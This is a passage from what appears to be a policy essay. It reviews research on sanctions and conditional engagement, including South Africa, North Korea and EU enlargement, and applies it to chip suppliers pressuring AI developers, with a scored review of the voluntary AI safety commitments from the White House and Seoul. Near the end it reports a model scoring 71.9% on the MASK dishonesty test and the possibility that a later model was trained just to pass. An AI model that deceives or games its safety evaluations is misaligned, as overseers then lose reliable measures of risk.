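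A threat works only if the target expects the sender to carry it out, so these results don't mean that threats are a stronger tool than sanctions. In many of the environmental cases, the target gave way within days of the sanctions starting, once it realised that the United States wasn't bluffing. The high rates also come from disputes over regulation, where less is at stake than in a war. But a demand for safety testing is more like a demand that a country enforce its labour laws than a demand that it give up territory, so these rates may be a better guide for AI than Pape's.

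A larger dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), includes threats that senders never carried out. According to *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (Drezner, 2011), the dataset's compilers found that the target made partial or total concessions in 30% of cases and that the two sides negotiated a settlement in another 25%. The success rate is therefore 30%, or 55% if settlements count. They probably should count for a supplier practising conditional engagement, since the supplier wants a bargain in which both sides give something. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025), a review of the research, also puts the rate at over 50% when threats are included.

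The political scientist Nicholas Miller found a similar pattern in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Sanctions mostly deterred states that had not yet begun a weapons programme. States that began one anyway had presumably decided that they could withstand sanctions, and people remember their defiance. If AI developers behave similarly, a standing rule that denies chips to laggards might help mostly by deterring companies from becoming laggards.

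Even when a threat of sanctions appears to work, the target's compliance still needs checking. Hufbauer credits the threat of sanctions alone with persuading South Korea and Taiwan to give up their pursuit of nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Pape agrees about South Korea, which cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but he counts Taiwan as a failure because it went on reprocessing fuel after promising not to.

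### Rates for coercing, constraining and signalling

All these rates measure changes in behaviour. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, which judged each aim separately, found that UN sanctions succeeded in coercing a target about 10% of the time, and in constraining it or sending a signal a little more than a quarter of the time. A government may thus have better odds of constraining an AI developer with weak safety practices than of reforming it, though neither aim succeeds in most cases.

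Targeted sanctions restrict particular people, companies or goods, for example by freezing a minister's foreign bank accounts. They became popular after the broad embargo on Iraq in the 1990s, which by one estimate caused at least 100,000 deaths among young children. Drezner concluded in a 2011 review that targeted sanctions had solved many of the political problems of broad embargoes, but found no systematic evidence that they won more concessions.

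The Global Sanctions Data Base, which listed more than 500 active sanctions in 2023, provides more recent estimates. Iacoviello reports that about 40% of the sanctions it records in defence of human rights fully or partly succeed, and that attempts to destabilise a government or change a specific policy fail much more often. Research he cites finds that the share of successful sanctions worldwide peaked in 2016.

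### What makes success more likely

Much of the advice on how to use sanctions rests on weak statistical evidence. Drury's *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* (1998) reanalysed the data from the book's second edition and found that most of the relationships behind its recommendations were not statistically significant. Hufbauer and colleagues ran their own tests for the third edition and acknowledge that several factors they consider important are not statistically significant either.

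The best-supported condition for success is that the demand is modest. In the third edition, senders succeeded in 51% of cases with limited goals, such as the release of a political prisoner. The rate was between 21% and 31% for more ambitious goals, such as a change of government. Pape, who disagrees with Hufbauer's team on most other points, also expects sanctions to work best on minor issues. Of the five cases he counts as successes, three were over issues he calls trivial.

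Sanctions probably also succeed more often when they cost the target more. Excluding Iraq, an extreme case, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its gross national product, and failed ones 1.6%. This was among the more robust results in the third edition. Pape found no significant relationship between cost and success, but he counted so few successes that he would have struggled to detect one.

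#### Friends and adversaries

Sanctions succeed more often against friendly countries than hostile ones. Hufbauer and colleagues report that they succeeded in 46% of cases when the sanctioning country and its target had been on cordial terms, 33% when relations were neutral and 19% when they were hostile. Most of the few successes against hostile targets also involved military force or the threat of it. Democracies gave way in 47% of cases, compared with 28% for autocracies. Both patterns have only modest statistical support after controlling for other factors.

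Drezner attributes the difference to how much future conflict each side expects. A country that expects more disputes with the sender worries that giving way now will weaken its position in later ones, so it may put up with sanctions that do it more harm than the concession would. An ally has less reason to worry about this and more reason to protect the wider relationship.

This finding is awkward for governments, which mostly want to influence adversaries. Drezner observes that advice to threaten friendly democracies over small matters is of little use to officials whose job is to change the behaviour of Iran or North Korea.

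#### Coalitions and substitutes

The evidence is mixed on whether sanctions work better when more senders take part. Hufbauer and colleagues scored international cooperation on a four-point scale, and the average was 2.1 for both successes and failures. Cooperation was higher in successful cases than in failed ones only when the demand was major. A large coalition may take a long time to assemble and then agree only on weak measures.

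Backing from an international organisation seems to help sanctions succeed. Drury found that cooperation among senders reduced the chance of success only when no international organisation was involved. In a reply to Hufbauer, Drezner suggested that targets expect informal coalitions to fall apart, and that endorsement by a body such as the UN Security Council makes this less likely.

A coalition's most important task is to stop the target from finding substitutes. Bryan Early, a political scientist who took part in the same exchange, studied nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. He looked for "trade-based sanctions busters", countries that greatly increase their trade with the target after the sanctions begin. A single one made the sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in a given year. Filling the gap can be very profitable because competitors from the sender's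 country have left the market.

Early found that America's closest military allies were far more likely than other countries to bust its sanctions. Japan, Britain, Spain, Canada and France all traded with Cuba during the American embargo, and Iran relied on the United Arab Emirates for decades. A government that restricts chip exports therefore can't assume that its allies will refuse the sales its own companies give up.

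Foreign aid can have a similar effect. When a target's aid rose by about $230 million in a year, sanctions were 9% less likely to succeed and 41% more likely to end in failure. But Drury found that countries trying to undermine sanctions succeeded only when the target had originally depended on the sender for its imports, presumably because other targets had lost little trade that a third party could replace.

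#### Speed

Hufbauer advises governments to impose sanctions at full strength from the start, because gradual pressure gives the target time to adapt. Iacoviello similarly argues that gradual sanctions between 2014 and 2022 allowed Russia to build an "economic fortress". In the third edition of Hufbauer's book, successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4 years. This is weak evidence for acting fast, because governments are reluctant to lift sanctions that have failed, which makes failed episodes last longer.

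Drezner objects that rushing to impose sanctions cuts short the threat stage, when most targets give way. Senders can follow both pieces of advice by first making a clear threat with a deadline, then imposing the full penalty if the target misses it.

### From states to companies

Companies will probably give way more readily than states. Pape argues that states hold out because nationalism makes people willing to suffer, and because rulers can shift the hardship onto those with little power. In Rhodesia, black people's incomes fell under sanctions while white people's standard of living rose. An AI developer has no population to bear the hardship for it, and its investors, staff and customers can leave. A developer that its government treats as a national champion may be an exception, because it could appeal to patriotism and ask for public money.

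American financial sanctions provide some direct evidence. Drezner reports that a warning from the US Treasury was enough to make foreign bankers stop dealing with terrorist organisations, because they feared losing access to American banks. In another reply to Hufbauer, Eric Lorber, then a doctoral student in political science, described how the Treasury made European and Asian companies choose between doing business in Iran and using American financial markets. Many closed their Iranian operations.

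However, the Treasury's position was unusually strong. Banks had no substitute for access to dollars, and the demand not to serve certain clients was simple, whereas a developer asked to run a safety test can run it badly or ignore the result. A chip supplier could get closer to the Treasury's position by asking for things that are easy to check, such as letting outside testers in before a release.

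Sanctions can also hurt companies they don't target. Iacoviello describes research on the American sanctions of 2014, which cut certain Russian companies off from foreign capital. Credit then became scarce inside Russia, and unsanctioned companies shrank more than sanctioned ones. A developer with weak safety practices that can't buy foreign chips might similarly outbid more careful local rivals for domestic ones.

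The success rates themselves don't carry over to AI developers. In the third edition, the typical sender's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's, and few chip suppliers have that kind of advantage over a leading AI developer. *When Do Imposed Economic Sanctions Work?* (2019), a review of the research, adds that the usual models of bargaining between states offer limited insight into sanctions on targets that aren't states.

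Drezner's point about future conflict applies to companies, especially across borders. A Chinese developer that accepted one American safety condition might reasonably expect more to follow. It would also have to believe it would gain something by complying, and Iacoviello sees little prospect that Washington will lift its controls on advanced chip technology, whatever China does.

The selection effect also applies to AI developers. If a developer quietly adds a safety test after a supplier hints at delaying its order, there is no public record, whereas a ban makes the news. Public cases will therefore tend to make leverage over developers look weaker than it is. But suppliers may also keep quiet about threats they dropped after they failed, so nobody can tell from the public cases how large the error is.

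## When has engagement between states worked?

Governments also try to change each other's behaviour by offering trade, aid or membership. No one has counted these attempts as thoroughly as Hufbauer's team counted sanctions, so the evidence comes mostly from case studies. Three of the best-documented cases are American policy towards South Africa in the 1980s, the 1994 nuclear deal with North Korea, and the European Union's expansion into eastern Europe.

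### South Africa

When Ronald Reagan became US president in 1981, South Africa's white minority government ruled through apartheid, a legal system of racial segregation that denied the black majority the vote. It also controlled neighbouring Namibia, which the United Nations wanted to make independent. Chester Crocker, the State Department's top official for Africa, designed a regional policy that became known as constructive engagement.

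*Chester Crocker on American Policies in Southern Africa* (1981) reproduces two statements in which Crocker explained the policy. He offered South Africa continued trade and investment and a closer relationship in return for its help in bringing Namibia to independence. He called apartheid repugnant, but he didn't name any law that the government had to repeal, set a deadline or threaten a penalty. On apartheid, then, the policy was close to unconditional engagement, with no specific terms against which anyone could check South Africa's compliance.

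Crocker asked people to judge the policy by its results, and on apartheid the results over the next five years were poor. A new constitution in 1983 gave the Indian and mixed-race minorities their own chambers of parliament but still excluded the black majority. Protests spread through the black townships from 1984, and the government declared states of emergency in 1985 and 1986. It repealed some apartheid laws in those years, including the ban on interracial marriage, but there is little sign that American persuasion was the reason.

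Ungar and Vale argued in *American Policy Towards South Africa* that the policy had also alienated black South Africans, the people it was supposed to help, from the United States. They noted that in 1982 the Reagan administration had expanded South African Airways' landing rights, which critics had often proposed revoking. Ungar and Vale wanted penalties that Washington would lift if conditions improved and tighten if they got worse.

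#### The Namibia bargain

The policy did better on Namibia, although it took seven years. In December 1988, South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed treaties under which South African forces would leave Namibia and Cuban forces would leave Angola. United Nations observers monitored both withdrawals, and Namibia became independent in 1990.

Crocker later defended his record in an interview with one of his students, Anderson, in *Engaging Conflict*. He called the policy "a striking success" and said that ending apartheid had never been the first step, because the region's wars had to be dealt with before that. He also described engagement as a way to test a government, and said it can and should be combined with pressure.

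Crocker's defence of constructive engagement is fairly convincing on Namibia, though American diplomacy was not the only cause. Heavy fighting in Angola in 1987 and 1988 had made the war more expensive for both sides, and South Africa was also under American sanctions by then. The policy worked in the part that had conditions. In 1981 Crocker had denied that South Africa's withdrawal from Namibia and Cuba's from Angola were preconditions for each other, but the final treaties tied the two together on a timetable.

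#### The Sullivan Principles

American companies in South Africa also had to choose whether to stay or leave. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister and the first black director of General Motors, proposed conditions for those that stayed. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles*, twelve companies signed his code in 1977. It committed them to desegregate their workplaces, employ people fairly, give equal pay for equal work, train black workers for better jobs, promote more of them to management, and improve employees' housing, schooling and health care.

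The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986) reported that an outside auditor, the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, rated every signatory to the code each year, and that companies paid between $1,200 and $8,400 a year towards running the programme. The Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, which opposed the code, objected that some companies spent over $100,000 on paperwork and still got a failing grade. Others refused to report or pay, and the programme dropped 30 of its 146 signatories in 1983. Investment publications often cited the ratings, so a company with a failing grade could expect questions about South Africa.

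Companies also signed because they feared harsher measures. The Los Angeles Times' *More U.S. Firms Join Opposition to Apartheid* reported that 20 to 25 companies had joined since the previous October, compared with nine in the year before. A senior vice president at Arthur D. Little thought that many of them felt pressure from sanctions bills in Congress. An AI safety code might similarly attract more signatories when a stricter law looks likely.

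The Sullivan Principles, a code of conduct for American companies in South Africa, changed some workplaces, but Webb (2023) concludes in *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* that they did little to threaten the most entrenched and violent forms of apartheid. In the late 1970s, around 350 American companies had direct operations in the country, and the code never had more than 150 signatories. In the early 1980s, the signatories employed less than 1% of South Africa's black workers. Still, workers at companies such as Ford and Colgate-Palmolive used the code's promises to press their employers for more, and gained political experience that helped them later.

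Sullivan himself gave up on the code. By 1985 it also required companies to work against apartheid laws, and in May that year he gave the government two years to abolish apartheid. When the deadline passed, he called for companies to leave. Part of the problem was that signatories controlled their own canteens and payrolls but not the law. A cloud provider that hosted a laggard's models and promised to improve safety would be in a similar position, since it could control how customers reach the models but not how the laggard trains them.

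#### Sanctions with a way out

In October 1986, Congress replaced persuasion with conditional exclusion. The *Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986* banned new American investment in South Africa, loans to its government, and imports of its coal, uranium, steel and farm products. It also listed what would end the sanctions. The government had to

- release Nelson Mandela and all other political prisoners
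- end the state of emergency and free the people detained under it
- legalise democratic political parties
- repeal the two laws that classified people by race and dictated where they could live
- agree to negotiate with representatives of the black majority without preconditions.

If the South African government released the prisoners, met three of the other four conditions and made substantial progress towards ending apartheid, the president could also suspend some or all of the sanctions unless Congress objected within 30 days. If it made no substantial progress within a year, American policy would be to add more sanctions. Congress also suggested that the United States and its allies offer South Africa aid in stages, in return for similar reforms. And it made a version of Sullivan's code compulsory for American employers with more than 25 staff in South Africa.

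Reagan had vetoed the bill. In his *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval a Bill*, he argued that black workers would be the first victims, including 23,000 sugar farmers and many of the half a million black people who worked in mining. He wanted more investment by companies that offered equal opportunity, and urged Americans to "stay and build, not cut and run". Congress overrode the veto. According to Time's *South Africa Laying Down the Law*, White House researchers could find only two other foreign-policy vetoes overridden that century.

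F. W. de Klerk, who became South Africa's president in 1989, freed Mandela, legalised the opposition and repealed the main apartheid laws. In July 1991, President George H. W. Bush (1991) announced that South Africa had met all five conditions for lifting sanctions, and he lifted them. The African National Congress, the main black opposition group, objected that the government had neither released all political prisoners nor allowed free political activity (Los Angeles Times, 1991). De Klerk praised Bush for resisting pressure to "shift the goal post".

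The written list made it harder for the United States to add new demands. Bush said the law left him "no flexibility". But the list didn't settle what counted as a political prisoner, and Bush's decision depended on the answer. A chip supplier that requires "adequate testing" would face a similar dispute over what counts as adequate.

#### What ended apartheid?

The sanctions may not have caused the reforms. Levy (1999), in *Sanctions on South Africa*, concluded that their role was probably very small and mainly psychological. He cited their limited economic impact and the long delay before political change, and suggested the collapse of the communist bloc as an alternative explanation. Bush, who had opposed the sanctions, gave de Klerk most of the credit but wouldn't say the sanctions had no effect.

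The timing does not show whether South Africa's government met the conditions in the American law because of the sanctions. The country's own opposition also demanded these changes, so the government could have been responding to protests at home. International banks had also refused to renew many of the country's loans in 1985, before Congress acted. They were mostly worried about losing money, but their withdrawal probably did more economic damage than the trade bans.

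Supporters of Reagan's constructive engagement with South Africa can also claim some credit for apartheid's peaceful end. *Incomplete Engagement* (1995) notes that the African National Congress came to power through a democratic process without the bloodbath many had predicted. But this is weak evidence for persuasion alone, because apartheid ended after years of sanctions, unrest and financial pressure.

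### North Korea

In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed fuel from its nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, which gave it the raw material for several plutonium bombs. The United States sought UN sanctions and considered bombing the site. After former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June, the two governments negotiated a deal called the Agreed Framework and signed it in October.

North Korea agreed to shut down the reactor and the plant that extracted plutonium from its fuel, stop building two larger reactors, and keep about 8,000 used fuel rods in sealed storage. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs, with a target date of 2003. It would also supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready, and move towards normal trade and diplomatic relations.

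The deal was staged so that neither side had to trust the other with everything at once. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would monitor the frozen sites from the start. But North Korea would not have to account fully for its past plutonium production until the new reactors were well under way, just before the key nuclear parts arrived. It would dismantle the old reactors only once the new ones were complete.

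#### What the freeze achieved

The freeze held for eight years and was a considerable success as a limit on capability. North Korea produced no plutonium at Yongbyon in that time, and the fuel rods, which contained enough for roughly five bombs, stayed in storage. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

The American side delivered late. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress a few weeks after it was signed and were reluctant to pay for the oil, which often arrived late. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the cost of the reactors, but builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. The United States kept most of its trade sanctions until 2000. North Korea caused some of the delay itself by sending a submarine into South Korean waters in 1996 and firing a rocket over Japan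 in 1998.

#### Who broke the deal?

In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, which is another route to a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, but North Korea denied this. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and extracted the plutonium from the stored rods. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

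The Bush administration said North Korea had cheated on the Agreed Framework. While still accepting American oil, North Korea had obtained centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The framework didn't mention enrichment directly, but it committed North Korea to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment plants.

Defenders of the deal reply that Washington had broken its promises first. The reactors were years late, and the two countries had never established normal relations. In January 2002, President George W. Bush had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". They also argue that he gave up a working freeze on plutonium because of an enrichment programme that was still far from producing a bomb.

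Both accounts are largely right. Late reactors don't justify a secret weapons programme, and North Korea may have wanted a second route to the bomb however well the United States behaved. But stopping the oil was a mistake, because it removed North Korea's reason to maintain the freeze without doing anything to stop enrichment.

North Korea kept the promise that inspectors could check while breaking another that they couldn't. An AI developer could similarly keep a promise to let testers examine its public models while training a more dangerous one elsewhere. Without a penalty smaller than ending the whole deal, the supplier might then have to choose between ignoring the breach and losing the safeguards that were working.

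### Joining the European Union

The European Union had a much larger reward to offer. After communism fell, most countries in central and eastern Europe wanted to join for the trade, the money and the protection from Russia. In 1993 the EU set three main conditions for joining: stable democratic institutions that protected human rights and minorities, a working market economy, and the ability to apply EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, checked progress and published yearly reports from 1998. Every existing member then had to approve each entry.

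Slovakia shows how the conditions worked. In 1997 the Commission judged it the region's only applicant to fail the democratic test, and the EU left it out of the first round of talks. Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar did little to change this, because fair treatment of the opposition would have threatened his hold on power. He lost office after the 1998 election. The next government included a Hungarian minority party and passed a law on minority languages. Membership talks began in 2000, and Slovakia joined in 2004 with nine other countries.

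In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), the political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier compared three explanations for such reforms: candidate countries wanted the reward, were persuaded through contact with the EU, or were looking for better policies anyway. They found that the reward explained most of the pattern. On democracy and human rights, a credible offer of membership worked when reform carried little domestic political risk for the government, and usually failed when it threatened the government's power. For the rest of EU law, credibility mattered more, and governments adopted most of the rules quickly once membership was a realistic prospect, even in areas where they had previously done little.

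Turkey abolished the death penalty and passed other major reforms in the early 2000s while seeking EU membership, and membership talks began in 2005. Reform slowed as the promise of membership weakened, with leaders in France and Germany opposed to admitting Turkey whatever it did. The Turkish government also had its own reasons to change course, so the weaker promise explains only part of the slowdown.

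#### After entry

Once a country has joined, the EU can no longer withhold membership. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary used the large majority it won in 2010 to rewrite the constitution, weaken the courts and tighten its control over the media. Poland's Law and Justice party took similar steps against the courts after 2015. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the other members agree that it has seriously and persistently broken the rules. Hungary and Poland each promised to block such a decision against the other.

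The EU later created a reward it could withhold. A regulation that took effect in 2021 lets the EU suspend payments when weak rule of law puts its budget at risk, and in December 2022 it froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds. Hungary passed some judicial reforms, and a year later the Commission released about €10 billion that it had withheld under separate rules. The release came just before a summit where the EU needed Hungary not to block membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued the Commission, arguing that Hungary hadn't met the conditions.

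Backsliding was not universal, however. In *After Conditionality* (2008), Sedelmeier found that in their first four years, the new members complied with EU law better than almost all the older ones. Courts could still enforce most of that law, and could eventually impose fines, whereas compliance with the democratic standards had depended much more on the prospect of membership. A developer that joins a safety body might also keep following the rules the body can enforce but drop those that were only a condition of entry.

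### What inducements can do

Like Baldwin, the political scientist Miroslav Nincic thinks researchers have neglected rewards. In *Getting What You Want* (2010), he describes two ways inducements can work. One is an exchange, such as oil for a plutonium freeze. The other is to change the target's politics by strengthening people who want better relations.

The second route may matter more than it seems, because several of the successes followed a change of leader. Slovakia reformed after Mečiar lost power, and South Africa after de Klerk replaced P. W. Botha. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) gives another example. In 1991 the United States refused Israel $10 billion in loan guarantees unless it stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir rejected the condition and lost the 1992 election, partly because of the dispute. His successor, Yitzhak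 Rabin, accepted it, although his government still finished thousands of homes already under construction.

Drezner counts this as economic coercion, but it was also a conditional offer of money. An offer to an AI developer might likewise fail to persuade its chief executive but still help a board member or investor who wants better safety practices.

Haass and O'Sullivan favour combining inducements with penalties and agreeing a clear sequence of steps in advance. The United States did this with Vietnam. In 1991 it presented a "road map" that tied better relations to peace in Cambodia and help in finding missing American soldiers. Vietnam cooperated, and the United States lifted its trade embargo in 1994 and restored diplomatic relations in 1995.

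#### The danger of funding the target

The main objection to inducements is that they strengthen a government whose conduct is the problem. Even a gift that can't be spent on weapons may free up other money that can. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States had guaranteed loans for Iraqi food imports, hoping to moderate Iraq's behaviour. South Korean investigators found that the Hyundai group had secretly sent North Korea about $500 million around the time of a 2000 summit. In both cases the target got money without having to change its military plans.

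The form of the reward can reduce this risk. The Agreed Framework provided heavy fuel oil because it is useful in power stations but not in tanks or aircraft. Even so, North Korea diverted some of an early delivery to industry, and the suppliers had to install meters to track the oil. Advanced chips would be harder to limit to safe uses in this way.

#### When conditions worked

| Policy | Condition | Could the sender still withhold the reward? | What followed |
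|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive engagement on apartheid | None | Yes, but it set no test | Minor reforms, then unrest and emergency rule |
| Namibia and Angola | Each army leaves if the other does | Yes, at each stage | Both armies left |
| Agreed Framework | Freeze plutonium production | Yes | Eight-year freeze, but secret work on enrichment |
| EU before entry | Democracy and EU law | Yes | Most candidates reformed |
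| EU after entry | Democracy and EU law | Only some funds | Hungary and Poland weakened their courts |

Contact without conditions had little visible effect on the conduct that mattered most. Conditions worked better while the target state believed it would get the reward if it complied and lose it if it cheated, as the compliance inequality predicts.

These are only a handful of cases, and researchers study them because they are famous. The EU's record covers more than ten countries, but the EU offered them all the same unusually valuable reward, and many of their voters wanted reform anyway. The cases without conditions also tend to involve harder demands, which may explain part of the difference in outcomes. Giving up apartheid threatened the South African government's survival, whereas adopting most EU rules was much easier for candidate countries.

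## What did the first safety commitments change?

When governments first asked AI developers for safety commitments, in 2023, they offered little in return and threatened even less. A company that signed got good publicity and perhaps a delay in regulation. If it broke its word, it risked criticism but not the loss of chips, customers or a licence. The early commitments therefore show what engagement achieves with almost no penalty attached. In the compliance inequality, q1 and q0 were nearly equal, so companies had a reason to keep only the promises that were easy to keep or that they would have kept anyway.

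### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to

- test their models for dangerous capabilities, using outsiders as well as their own staff
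- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to label AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and can't do, along with safety test results
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

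The commitments were loosely worded. The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that never overtook GPT-4 had arguably promised nothing about its own models. The September text covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Companies also promised to protect children without specifying how, and the White House set up no way to check what they did.

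*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case independently and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team discussed the rest.

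| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was just over 50%. As the inequality predicts, companies did best on commitments that were easy to keep. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies whose testing covered every risk the White House had listed. The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

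#### Inaction or silence?

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence from the company. The company may still have acted, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Secrecy is easiest to justify for the security of model weights, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. The 17% could reflect poor security, sensible discretion or some of each. Several of the companies that scored zero also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

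High scores can mislead too. The average score for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, but half the companies passed automatically because they had no models that make sound or images. The scores also depend on documents, so a company that published a good policy and then ignored it would still get the points.

The study also has no baseline from before the commitments. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. This would be a selection effect, in which the companies with the least to change signed first. The scores measure what signatories had disclosed by the end of 2024, but we can't tell from them how much of it the White House caused.

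The record on individual promises suggests that many companies did the minimum. A year after the first signatures, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who found that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. For example, they had promised to reward people who report flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran reward schemes but excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Stein-Perlman thought the promise was so vague that even these schemes arguably kept it.

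Several people told Transformer that the commitments were still a good first step, because they were quicker than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in action. This is partly right, since the next round of commitments called for all the other companies to adopt frontier safety frameworks, which a few companies had developed for themselves.

### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

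At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which Britain and South Korea hosted, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American, and the others included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model approached them. If it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. It also promised to publish a framework covering all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This last promise was much easier to check than any commitment the White House had obtained, because it required one public document by a set date.

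METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

| When the first version appeared | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic |
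| Around the February 2025 deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) |
| Not on METR's list | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, seven of them around the deadline. This is the best evidence that a voluntary commitment changed what developers did. Meta and Amazon had been among the first to sign the White House commitments but produced no framework until the Paris summit approached. The only penalty for missing the deadline was embarrassment, which seems to have been enough to get most of the large companies to publish.

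The Seoul commitments at least got companies to write safety frameworks. METR found that three of the twelve frameworks, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, set no capability thresholds, although thresholds were central to the commitments. Four, from Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI, set no conditions for halting a model's development. All twelve included a section on how the company might update its framework.

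Some of the eight missing companies had little reason to write one because they don't build models near the frontier, but that doesn't explain all eight.

### Two signatories that lagged

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published its draft on time, but much of it was placeholders. A fuller version followed in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes what happened next. The new framework contained an unusually clear rule, under which xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say what they believe to be true. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%.

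xAI explained that the model was for writing software, so the threshold didn't apply. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group called The Midas Project, objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own than in one that chats. The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. It may have become more honest, or xAI may have trained it until it just passed, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Either way, a clear numerical rule made the first breach visible within days. A vaguer framework would have hidden it.

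Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published no framework by June 2026, two years after promising one. But the Future of Life Institute found it more transparent than its Chinese peers, with some safety research built into its products and some capacity to respond to incidents. The company seems to pay little attention to promises made at foreign summits, but it doesn't seem to reject safety work.

In December 2024, Zhipu also signed a set of AI safety commitments in China, along with sixteen other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. The commitments were organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese trade body with close links to the government. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and research the risks of frontier systems. Much of this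 resembles the Seoul commitments, but the Chinese companies did not promise to set thresholds or to stop work on a model that crossed them. Zhipu could therefore meet its Chinese commitments while breaking the Seoul ones.

Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published framework by mid-2026 either. According to the Future of Life Institute, the ratings of all three companies largely reflect the rules Chinese developers work under rather than any independent lead on safety. If so, the leverage over them lies with the Chinese government, because it can stop them from offering a chatbot to the public, while a summit pledge carries no comparable threat.

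### The leaders retreat

A voluntary promise is easy to keep until it affects the company's plans. In 2023 and 2024, when companies first promised to pause if their models became too dangerous, no model was close to the thresholds. By 2026 some were, and keeping the promise could have meant holding back a product worth billions of dollars, while the benefits of keeping it had hardly changed.

Anthropic had made the strongest pledge. Its Responsible Scaling Policy listed capabilities that would each require particular safeguards, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. OpenAI had already changed its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind revised its framework to describe some protections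 as recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that they would do little good if only one company adopted them. Meta had promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical risk threshold if the risk couldn't be reduced. The Future of Life Institute judged that Meta, too, had weakened or dropped its pledge.

#### The companies' reasons

The main reason companies give is competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". On this view, a careful developer that pauses alone loses its lead to less careful ones without making the world safer.

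Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a less familiar reason, which Gallagher quotes. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could force a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

A chip supplier could easily create the same problem by cutting off any developer whose tests revealed a dangerous model, since developers would then have a reason to test badly. The supplier would do better to require competent outsiders to run the tests, and to make access to chips depend on how the developer responds to the results.

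#### The critics' reply

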